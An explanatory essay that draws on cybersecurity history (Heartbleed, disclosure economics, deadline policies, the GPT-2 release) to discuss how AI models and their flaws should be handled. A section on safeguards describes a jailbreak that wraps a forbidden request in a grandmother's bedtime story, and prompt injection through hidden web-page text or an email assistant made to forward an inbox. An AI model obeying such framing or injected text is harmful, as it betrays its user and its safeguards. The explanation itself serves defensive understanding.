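# Lessons from cybersecurity for deploying general-purpose AI models: dual-use tools, proliferation and vulnerability disclosure

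## Software vulnerabilities, exploits and general-purpose AI models

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and their data from deliberate misuse. Much cybersecurity knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for harm and for legitimate work, including defence. For example, a server's owner can use a description of how to break into it to find what needs repair, while a thief can use the same description to get in. Over some forty years, the field has developed ways to manage this problem. Researchers report flaws to software makers before they tell the public, companies and governments buy working attacks, and legislators have tried to restrict attack tools, though secret tools have still leaked.

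General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, raise questions similar to those in cybersecurity. Their developers have to decide who may use a capability that helps both attackers and defenders, what to do when an outsider finds a flaw in a model, and whether to let anyone download the model. The two fields have also overlapped directly since April 2026, because models now find many software flaws. How far the answers from cybersecurity apply to AI models depends on how software breaks and how people repair it. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 illustrates most of this process.

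### Heartbleed, from mistake to patch

OpenSSL is a free library (ready-made code that other programs build in) that encrypts traffic, for example between a browser and a bank. In March 2012 its maintainers released a version with a small new feature, the "heartbeat", which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a message containing some data and a number giving the data's length, and the other sends the same data back. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that the receiving computer never checked the stated length against the data that had arrived.

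Suppose the data is the word "tulip" and the stated length is 60,000. A vulnerable server would send back "tulip" and the next 59,995 bytes of whatever was next to it in memory. The length field was two bytes wide, which limited each reply to about 64 kilobytes. The sender could not choose what came back but could repeat the request, and a busy server's memory holds passwords and sometimes the server's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity.

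A software vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist long before anyone exploits it, and finding it can be much harder or easier than exploiting it. Heartbleed sat in released code for two years before anyone reported it, but exploiting it with a doctored message then took almost no skill. Other vulnerabilities are easy to spot and very hard to exploit.

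The repair, like the mistake, was small. A heartbeat message consists of one byte for its type, two for the length of the data, the data itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. In *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, Henson (2014) added a fix that two colleagues had prepared. With the fix, the software discards a message if 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 exceeds the length of the message received. A change like this, which removes a vulnerability once users install it, is called a patch.

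Getting the patch to users without alerting attackers was harder. Neel Mehta of Google was the finder, the person who discovers a vulnerability. Durumeric and colleagues date his discovery to 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers that day and told the vendor, the OpenSSL project, on 1 April. ("Vendor" means whoever maintains the software, even if it is free.) On 2 April the security firm Codenomicon independently found the same bug and reported it to Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, which acted as coordinator, the party that passes information between finder and vendor.

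This was an attempt at coordinated disclosure, in which the vendor is told first and the public later, usually after a fixed period. An embargo is the period in which those told of a vulnerability agree to keep it secret, and in this case access to the information was uneven. CloudFlare, Akamai and Facebook knew in advance, several Linux distributions heard less than a day ahead, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the bug when the public did. OpenSSL's core team decided to publish after hearing that two groups had found the bug separately. Their concern was sensible, since a third finder might have kept the bug secret and used it. Much of the argument about secrecy depends on the rediscovery rate, which is the chance per year that someone else independently finds a vulnerability that its holder keeps secret.

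Until the patch came out on 7 April, Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before its vendor knows of it or has a fix. It is less clear whether any attacker did use it in that time. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attempt before disclosure. But their recordings covered only some months of the two years, and a careful attack on a few targets elsewhere would not appear in them.

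### What happened after publication

In a public notice of a few sentences, OpenSSL (2014) named the missing check and the affected versions, told users to upgrade, and explained how those who could not upgrade could rebuild the software without the heartbeat. The bug also received a CVE record, a public entry that gives a known vulnerability a unique number so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Heartbleed's number is CVE-2014-0160, and the copy of its record in the GCVE (2014) vulnerability database marks the bug as actively exploited.

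Attackers can learn what to exploit from the same notice that users need to repair their systems. Durumeric and colleagues recorded the first exploit attempt 21 hours and 29 minutes after the Heartbleed announcement. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. Two thirds came from a single public service that let people check whether a site was vulnerable, and these were counted because the check and the attack use nearly the same message. The researchers' own scanner requested only padding, which proved the flaw without reading anyone's memory. Attackers seem to have done real damage outside the networks that the researchers watched. Fortune (2015) reported that Heartbleed was blamed for the theft of 4.5 million patient records from Community Health Systems, an American hospital group.

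Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the flaw was disclosed. Large sites responded quickly, and all but five of the top hundred were safe within 22 hours. Two days after disclosure, 11.5% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. By 4 June the share had fallen to 3.1%, with most of the decline in the first two weeks.

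Operators who were slow to patch Heartbleed seem to have known about it already. Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers emailed lists of vulnerable machines to a random half of the network operators that still had them. Eight days later, 39.5% of those operators had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, but they had overlooked the machines in question or did not control them. The sample is small, but the answers fit the experiment's evidence that a list of specific machines prompted some operators to patch when worldwide news coverage had not.

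More than half of the 588,686 systems that one scan found vulnerable to Heartbleed were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, which their administrators probably could not patch at the time. Three years after the patch was released, SecurityWeek's *Heartbleed Still Affects 200,000 Devices* reported that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, could still find nearly 200,000 vulnerable devices.

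A patch also doesn't undo earlier leaks. An attacker who had copied a server's private key could still impersonate the site after the patch, so operators also needed a new key and a new certificate, the public document that links the key to the site. Among the popular sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, so anyone who had stolen it could still impersonate them. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) drew on all the certificates from the top million sites and found that over 73% of the vulnerable ones had not been reissued after three weeks.

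Heartbleed is a useful standard for comparison with AI models because it was in most respects an easy case. The mistake was one line long, a correct fix was available on the day of the announcement, and the publicity was enormous. The repair still took weeks where it went well and years where it did not.

### Models, weights and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do many kinds of tasks in many settings. Companies build one such model into many products, from search engines to programming assistants, much as they do with OpenSSL.

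A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To write a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations to work out which fragment of a word is likely to come next. It then repeats the process for each later fragment. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments over huge quantities of text, and no programmer writes them by hand. The program that runs the calculations is ordinary by comparison, so anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware has the model.

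The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's computers. Users send text over the internet and receive text back, and the developer can monitor the traffic, close accounts, withdraw the model or quickly change it. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded or make anyone switch to the new one.

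Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop harmful use of a model. If a secret recipe for ginger cake stood in for something dangerous, the developer could train the model to refuse requests for it, run a separate program that blocks any reply containing the ingredients, check the logs for people who keep trying, and ban them. Only the training still applies to a downloaded copy of the model, and further training can undo it.

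A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model whose safeguards block direct requests for a cake recipe may well provide it if the user asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother reads the recipe aloud, including the quantities.

In prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The user need not intend any harm. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page about tulips, to which someone has added a line in white text on a white background telling any AI to finish with a joke about ducks. The model then ends its summary with a joke about ducks. This happens because a model receives instructions and reading material as one stream of text and can confuse the two. The joke is harmless, but an assistant with access to email might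 follow an injected instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger.

### Three roles for a model in cybersecurity

People who draw lessons from cybersecurity for AI often make different comparisons, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. A model can be a tool, a product and something people copy, and each of these has its own counterpart in cybersecurity, with its own body of practice.

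General-purpose AI models can be used as attack tools to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, reports that AI agents (models that plan and carry out a task over many steps) can now find vulnerabilities in real software and prove them without human help. For the best systems, including open-weight ones, about nine in ten reports are correct. The survey also cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced a complete attack on browser software in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners under its Project Glasswing. Real attacks have not visibly sped up so far. The median time from a vulnerability's CVE record to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities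 has stayed between two and five days since 2022.

When a general-purpose AI model is used to find vulnerabilities, the relevant cybersecurity practice is the handling of dual-use tools. Security professionals attack their own systems to test them, so the field has mostly argued about who should have such tools and on what terms. The equivalent for AI is trusted access, which means giving a model's riskier capabilities only to vetted users. The vulnerabilities a model finds need to be handled separately. For example, a vulnerability in OpenSSL needs coordinated disclosure and a patch whether a person or a model found it.

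Like other software, models also have flaws of their own. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition is broader than that of a software vulnerability. It covers both the ginger-cake jailbreak and a model that gives dangerous advice to someone who meant no harm.

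The corresponding practice in cybersecurity is vulnerability reporting, which includes coordinated disclosure, the patch that should follow, and arrangements that encourage outsiders to report flaws. One such arrangement is the bug bounty, a vendor's payment for a valid report of a flaw. Another is safe harbour, a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. Vulnerability reporting suits AI models less well than it appears to. Heartbleed affected a vast number of products, but they shared one piece of code, which one vendor could fix. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many developers' models at once. Those models have no common code to repair, so each developer needs a separate report and remedy.

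Finally, a model, like a leaked exploit, is a capability that people can copy. Proliferation, in cybersecurity, is the spread of a tool or capability beyond those who first had it. The relevant practices come from organisations that hold secret exploits. They guard these exploits against theft, weigh the benefit of keeping a vulnerability secret against the benefit of telling the vendor, and rush to get the patch installed after a leak.

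The comparison between exploits and AI models is weakest when it comes to patching. An exploit depends on its vulnerability, so stolen copies become less useful as more users install the patch. Heartbleed's exploit is still in circulation but now works against very few systems. A model that can search for vulnerabilities does not depend on any one of them, so a copy of it can look for new ones even after everything it has found is patched.

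## When publishing a weakness helps defenders more than attackers

OpenSSL's notice of April 2014 gave users and attackers the same facts about Heartbleed. People in security have long argued over whether such notices do more good than harm. Swire (2004) addressed this question in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. His message announcing the article, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), contrasts a saying in favor of disclosure, that there is no security through obscurity, with a military one in favor of secrecy, that loose lips sink ships.

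Each saying can be right in its own setting. An attacker can probe a website remotely thousands of times and learn something from each failure, so its weaknesses tend not to stay hidden, and outside programmers who hear of one can help fix it. An army gets no such help from publishing a map of its minefield, and without the map an enemy takes heavy losses to learn where the mines are. Swire's model includes a variable for how much attackers learn from each attack, but *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that he ranks such factors only as high or low.

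Swire also concluded that computer security does not differ in principle from physical security. Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, replied that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked their computer. If defenders keep a weakness secret and can't see attacks, they can't tell whether attackers already know about it.

### What tips the balance

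Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, split the question into factors that a researcher can check before publishing. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress. Publishing could therefore still be worthwhile even if, under their framework, it would help attackers more than defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. If so, publication helps attackers little, as may well have been the case with Heartbleed. Researchers sometimes add that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because if everyone in a field used it, the field would publish everything. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.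 That seems right as a rule for a field, though it is hard on a researcher whose rivals really are about to publish.

Attackers must also be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others would take years of further work to use. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A ready-made exploit widens it to include people with almost no skill. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, program code helps people who could not have written it, and a model's weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

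Reporting a weakness is valuable to defenders when a system has many hidden ones, but it adds little when a technology has a single obvious misuse that they already know about. Even a useful warning needs people to act on it, and the disclosure of the Heartbleed bug brought many people to OpenSSL. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), the number of code changes each month had tripled by the end of 2016, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

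This effort helps only if a fix exists and people can afford to apply it widely. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal, and Shevlane and Dafoe use the dispute to show how a practice that suits one field can do harm in another.

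These last two factors usually favour disclosure for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Someone else is also fairly likely to discover the same vulnerability independently. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that publishing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. There are significant exceptions, such as the printers and firewalls that stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed for years.

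### GPT-2 and the borrowed argument

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but withheld the weights of its larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It planned to publish the larger versions later, in a staged release, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

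OpenAI's critics also took their arguments from cybersecurity. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, to study the threat. They published its code, gave the weights of the larger versions to researchers who emailed them, and released those weights to everyone several months later. They argued that malicious people could easily build such a model and that defenders needed to study one. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When he later released his own team's model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important, as in security research.

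Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several. The replication is fair evidence that people with modest means could produce similar weights. But the students worked from OpenAI's published research, so they did not show that outsiders would have come up with GPT-2 independently. Shevlane and Dafoe make the general point that many people can rebuild a model from a paper but far fewer could have come up with the ideas in it.

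The comparison with a one-month embargo also depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness in that time. A software vendor can write a patch. Nobody could write one for GPT-2, because the weakness was people's habit of assuming that fluent text comes from a person who means it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is useful and deeply ingrained, so a company could not stop relying on it without some disruption.

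Some people hoped that software could detect machine-written text, perhaps using the same model that produced it, which would be a benefit of publication. However, Grover's makers found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, it did worse on the rest until they trained it on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Large platforms such as Facebook also employed many AI researchers, so the defenders who most needed the knowledge were probably among those best able to discover it without publication.

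Another objection was that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use for propaganda. Grover and a Salesforce model soon partly solved this problem by letting users specify details such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to judge the line of research a paper contributes to, including the models likely to follow.

They tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from general properties of the two fields rather than from a count of cases, so the size of that fraction is a judgement. Their main point, which doesn't depend on the fraction, is that the 2019 arguments for openness relied on facts about software, such as the existence of patches, that nobody had shown to hold for AI.

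### Whether finding bugs uses them up

Even for software, the case for openness takes for granted that honest researchers leave fewer bugs for attackers to find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted this. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability that nobody else knows about. If she publishes it along with a patch, attackers use it against people who are slow to install the patch, at a cost C_pub. If she stays quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker also finds it, which has probability p_r. That attacker would exploit it privately for a while, at a cost C_priv, until others noticed and the public phase followed. Publishing then reduces the expected harm only if

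p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if private exploitation did a quarter as much damage as the public phase, p_r would have to be above 80%. Rescorla also assumed that everyone who rediscovers a bug is an attacker, which overstates the benefit of publication.

p_r depends on how many bugs there are. If a program has ten, the next person to search may well find the same one, but if it has ten thousand this is very unlikely. A small supply should also run down, so that reports become rarer as the program ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a US government database of vulnerabilities and found no clear one in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities and ignored several biases that exaggerate any decline, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years at best. The data were also consistent with no decline, in which case p_r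 would be close to zero and publication would almost always do harm.

Even if somebody will eventually find every bug, publishing today brings the harm forward, and most people would rather suffer a given loss later. Discounting future harm at 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that publication is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by an honest finder. He thought that unlikely, partly because attackers' secrets seemed to leak within about a month. His source for that figure was a mailing list post, so this part of his argument is weaker than the rest. Another correspondent objected, from long experience, that people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question and had been studied too little.

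*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) gave a first answer, which Ozment and Schechter revised with more data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers made security a priority. They used OpenBSD's history of changes to work out when each bug had entered the code, because Rescorla's database did not record this reliably. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study period. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that 67.6% of the vulnerabilities present at the start had been found.

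So the supply of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD did shrink, though slowly. Half of the old vulnerabilities that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. OpenBSD's developers worked unusually hard at finding bugs, which limits how far the result applies to other software. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were looking, so fewer reports could mean that fewer people searched. The opposite happened with OpenSSL after Heartbleed, when a burst of attention made the program look worse, with 91 vulnerabilities found, even as it was getting better. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

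### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how much depends on rediscovery. It is only an illustration, and I chose all its numbers for convenience except the rediscovery rates.

Suppose that attackers who know of a flaw do harm at a rate of h a year. The finder keeps the flaw secret and unfixed for T years, and attackers rediscover it at a constant rate r. The chance that they know of it by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up the harm over the whole period gives an expected total of

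h[T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r]

If the finder publishes the flaw with a patch, all attackers learn of it at once. Let k be the factor by which this raises the harm, and τ the average delay, in years, before users install the patch. The total harm is then h·k·τ. If the finder publishes it without a patch, the harm continues for the full period T and totals h·k·T.

The table assumes T = 5, k = 5 and τ = 0.25, where this value of τ means users take three months on average to patch. CyberScoop reported estimates of r from under 6% to nearly 20% a year, so the table uses 0.057 and 0.2.

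| Expected harm over five years | r = 0.057 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfixed | 0.65h | 1.84h |
| Published with a patch | 1.25h | 1.25h |
| Published with no patch | 25h | 25h |

At the lower rate, secrecy does about half as much harm as publication with a patch, and at the higher rate it does about 50% more. The two do equal harm at a rate of about 0.12. If OpenBSD's old vulnerabilities had come to light at a steady rate, finding 67.6% of them in seven and a half years would imply a rate of about 0.15. This is a very rough comparison, because the rate fell over time and most of the finders were presumably honest. But it's quite plausible that real software is close to the break-even rate, where reasonable people could disagree about whether to publish a given bug.

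Slow patching can also make publication more harmful than secrecy, even at r = 0.2, if the average delay is longer than about four and a half months. Without a patch, publication is worse whatever the rediscovery rate. In this example it does 25h of harm, while secrecy does at most 5h, even if attackers know of the flaw from the first day.

The calculation also supports coordinated disclosure. If the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes three months later with a patch, the wait adds only about 0.006h at the higher rediscovery rate, because attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in that time. If an attacker already knows of the flaw, the wait adds 0.25h, so signs of attacks are a good reason to shorten the embargo.

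The calculation's biggest omission is that publicity pushes vendors to fix flaws. It assumes that a flaw kept secret would stay unfixed for five years, but a vendor that expects publication in three months has a strong reason to finish a patch by then, whereas it may never start one if it expects silence. Rescorla set this effect aside in a footnote because there was no good data for it and some anecdotes against it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) puts the effect at the centre. In its model, a public body chooses the deadline, knowing that it will affect both how fast the vendor writes the patch and how good the patch is.

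A vendor pays for the patch, but its customers bear most of the damage from attacks, so a vendor left alone tends to move more slowly than its customers would want. A deadline gives it a stronger reason to act quickly. If the deadline is too short, attackers get the details before a patch exists, or users get a rushed patch that may not work. The best deadline balances the harm from delay against these risks, and it should be shorter where the vendor could work faster. Later evidence suggests that deadlines do speed up fixes, which would make the case for publication stronger than the table implies.

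Several other effects are missing. *Network Security*, an economics paper, points out that an update protects only those who install it, while its release helps attackers work out the flaw from it. A vague notice therefore cannot by itself bring the factor k down to one. But programmers can learn from a published bug how to avoid a whole class of similar ones, and Rescorla exempted research into new kinds of vulnerability from his doubts. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a hacker who has to pay to search for zero-days, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if searching is cheap. This fits the table, since cheap searching means a high r. AI models that find vulnerabilities cheaply should therefore strengthen the case for telling vendors, provided that vendors can keep up.

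### Four things one might publish

Most of the factors favour publishing an ordinary software bug after an embargo. Someone else may well find it, one vendor can usually repair it, and the repair removes the bug for everyone who installs it. The exceptions are mostly bugs in products that nobody can update or whose vendor has gone out of business. For these, an exact description mainly helps attackers, unless users can protect themselves another way, such as by switching off the affected feature.

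A jailbreak resembles a software bug in some respects. Anyone with an account can look for one by typing, so rediscovery is probably common, and anyone who can copy and paste can use it. The developer of a hosted model can also respond centrally, which makes τ very small. But the response may not fix the underlying weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is superficial or built into the fundamentals of a system. A filter that blocks a story about a grandmother's cake recipe may let through the same story about an uncle. If it does, the published method stays useful after the published example stops working, and the case is closer to the row with no patch.

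One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and on downloaded copies that nobody can repair. The framework therefore supports telling every affected developer privately, then publishing enough for other researchers to study the weakness while withholding ready-to-use prompts.

News that a model can do something harmful, such as help with an attack, warns possible victims and gives attackers comparatively little, although it does tell them what to try. The effect of publishing instructions for getting the model to do it, by contrast, depends on what the attack would target. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, and that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Publishing methods in cases like these would help attackers far more than defenders.

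The case for sharing is much stronger when the capability is finding software vulnerabilities. Shevlane and Dafoe argued for treating AI differently from software mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. A model that attacks software exploits flaws that vendors can patch, and defenders can use the same model to find them first. I think this weakens their argument considerably for cyber capabilities, though it leaves open who should get access first. If attackers and defenders get the capability on the same day, attackers can start at once, while defenders still have to find the flaws, write the patches and get users to install them.

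Publishing model weights gives people the capability itself. The people who gain most are those who could use the model but could not have afforded to train it. Some of them are defenders, who can study the model closely or run it on private systems. But the release is irreversible, and delaying it helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, for instance by repairing software with the model before attackers have access to it. The staged release of GPT-2 provided such a delay, but it was never clear who was supposed to do what during it.

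The danger of releasing a model's weights also depends heavily on what is already available. If equally capable weights have been public for a year, another set probably adds little danger. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration, for the same reason that they reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon. I would accept it when the earlier release has already happened, because holding back now cannot reverse it. The argument is much weaker when a rival model is only expected, since that expectation may itself lead each developer to publish.

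## How a software vulnerability is reported, fixed and made public

A finder who chooses coordinated disclosure still has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait, and what to do if the vendor denies the problem. The security industry settled these questions mostly by custom, after years of disputes between finders and vendors.

### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a vulnerability can report it, publish it, sell it to an exploit broker or do nothing. Suppose she finds that a photo viewer crashes on certain pictures, and that an attacker could build a picture that uses the crash to take over the computer. To report it, she needs to reach someone who can fix it, which may not be the company that sells the viewer, since the faulty code often belongs to a free library that the company built in. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software,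 reports directly to whoever is responsible for the fix, generally through an official security contact (Google Project Zero, 2019). Some vendors have no such contact, or have one whose messages nobody reads. The finder can then go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has contacts across the industry.

A good report lists the affected versions and the steps that trigger the bug, usually with a proof of concept (a small program or file that demonstrates it). The vendor then tries to reproduce the problem and decides whether it is real. Some reports are too vague to reproduce, and some vendors dismiss good ones because a fix costs money. If a vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero stops treating the report as a vulnerability, so the vendor loses the embargo. Project Zero then publishes the details as an ordinary bug, along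 with its assessment of the vendor's response.

The vendor also rates the bug's severity, often using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30243* (2026) copies the entry for an unpublished flaw with a score of 6.5. According to the score's components, an attacker would already need an ordinary account on the computer and could make a system unavailable, but could not read or change data. Finders and vendors sometimes argue about these scores because a high score earns the finder credit and gives the vendor urgent work.

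The vendor is responsible for writing the patch, though finders often suggest one. Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. Open-source projects face a further difficulty because anyone can read their code changes. Project Zero considers a public code change usually equivalent to disclosure, even if the programmers don't label it as a security fix, because attackers study such changes to find vulnerabilities.

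During the embargo, the finder and vendor have to decide who else should know. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", when one company has finished a fix but the companies that use its code in their products have not yet adopted it. For example, the maker of a phone chip might repair its driver in May, but the phone's owner might not get the update until September. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A company that depends on the product can start asking questions based on this information, which probably isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

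The bug also needs a CVE number, which consists of a year and a serial number. The American research organisation MITRE has run the CVE system since 1999 with government money. Several hundred organisations, many of them vendors, can issue numbers for the products they cover. Each number has a short record with a description, the affected versions and links to further information. Confusion arises when a vendor is slow to issue a number or when two parties issue different numbers for the same bug. To avoid this, Google (2015) asked for a number to appear in the first public mention of a bug. The system also depends on a single funder, and in April 2025 MITRE's contract came within a day of lapsing. Its workload is growing too, with monthly CVE disclosures doubling in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

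The vendor then publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the bug and the remedy, and has to choose how much detail to include. With too little, administrators cannot judge how urgent the update is, but including a proof of concept may save an attacker some work. It is then up to users to install the patch, though they took no part in the earlier decisions and may never read the advisory.

### Where the deadlines came from

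A short history by four Comcast employees, published by Aspen Digital, describes a time when researchers sometimes published vulnerabilities immediately, vendors occasionally denied them outright, and many people treated researchers as attackers. CERT/CC was founded in 1988, after a self-spreading program disabled much of the early internet, and it passed reports to vendors privately. Many people who found vulnerabilities thought this let vendors take as long as they liked to fix them, and from 1993 they could post full details to Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Another list, Full Disclosure, followed in 2002 for people who wanted less moderation.

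Vendors strongly objected to researchers publishing details that attackers could use. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy" and asked researchers to withhold such details. Those who agreed with him called their preferred approach "responsible disclosure", which implied that researchers who did otherwise were irresponsible. Microsoft later replaced the term with "coordinated disclosure".

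CERT/CC had adopted a compromise in 2000 that gave vendors time to prepare a patch without letting them delay publication indefinitely. It would publish a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, but could move the date in unusual cases, such as active attacks or a flaw in a technical standard.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which began in 2005, buys vulnerabilities from independent finders, reports them to the vendors and generally gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. Finders get paid for work they might otherwise do for nothing or sell to a broker. ZDI reported the flaw with the score of 6.5 on 31 March 2026 and gave the vendor until 29 July. ZDI's owner sells security products that can block attacks on the flaws before a patch exists. TrendAI (2026), the business that now runs ZDI, claims that its customers get protection an average of three months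 ahead of the rest of the industry. This early protection is worth more when vendors are slow, so the owner's complaint that vendors increasingly neglect to patch reported flaws deserves independent checking.

When Google's Project Zero began in 2014, it gave vendors a strict limit of 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when to disclose flaws, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. The new policy soon caused conflict with vendors. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that Project Zero published a Microsoft flaw on 11 January 2015, two days before Microsoft was due to patch it, and published unpatched Apple flaws within two weeks. Google kept the deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled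 a patch.

Two international standards describe how a vendor should handle a vulnerability. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing the flaw in between. Neither standard sets a deadline in days, so finders and coordinators set their own.

### What the policies now require

Project Zero has changed its policy several times on whether to publish as soon as the deadline passes or give users extra time to install the patch. In 2020 it published every bug on day 90, fixed or not, hoping that vendors would patch early to leave time for installation. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly vendors produced patches. The team therefore set separate periods for producing a patch and installing it. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor produced a patch within 90 days, the team published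 the details 30 days after the patch. For example, it published on day 77 if the patch came on day 47, and on day 113 if the patch came on day 83. A vendor that missed day 90 without a grace period got no extra time.

Willis expected to shorten these periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they were still 90 and 30 days in 2026. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced a much larger change. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) sets out the schedule. Three days later Anthropic, whose models find vulnerabilities in other people's software, announced a cut to its own disclosure deadline. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) describes the cut.

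| Who publishes | Deadline after the report | If a patch exists earlier |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, adjustable in unusual cases | Timing depends on the case |
| ZDI | 120 days | Coordinates an advisory with the vendor |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, plus up to 14 days' grace | Details 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 days, no grace | No change to the date |
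| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | No change to the date |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | No change to the date |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for others | Full details 30 days after the patch |

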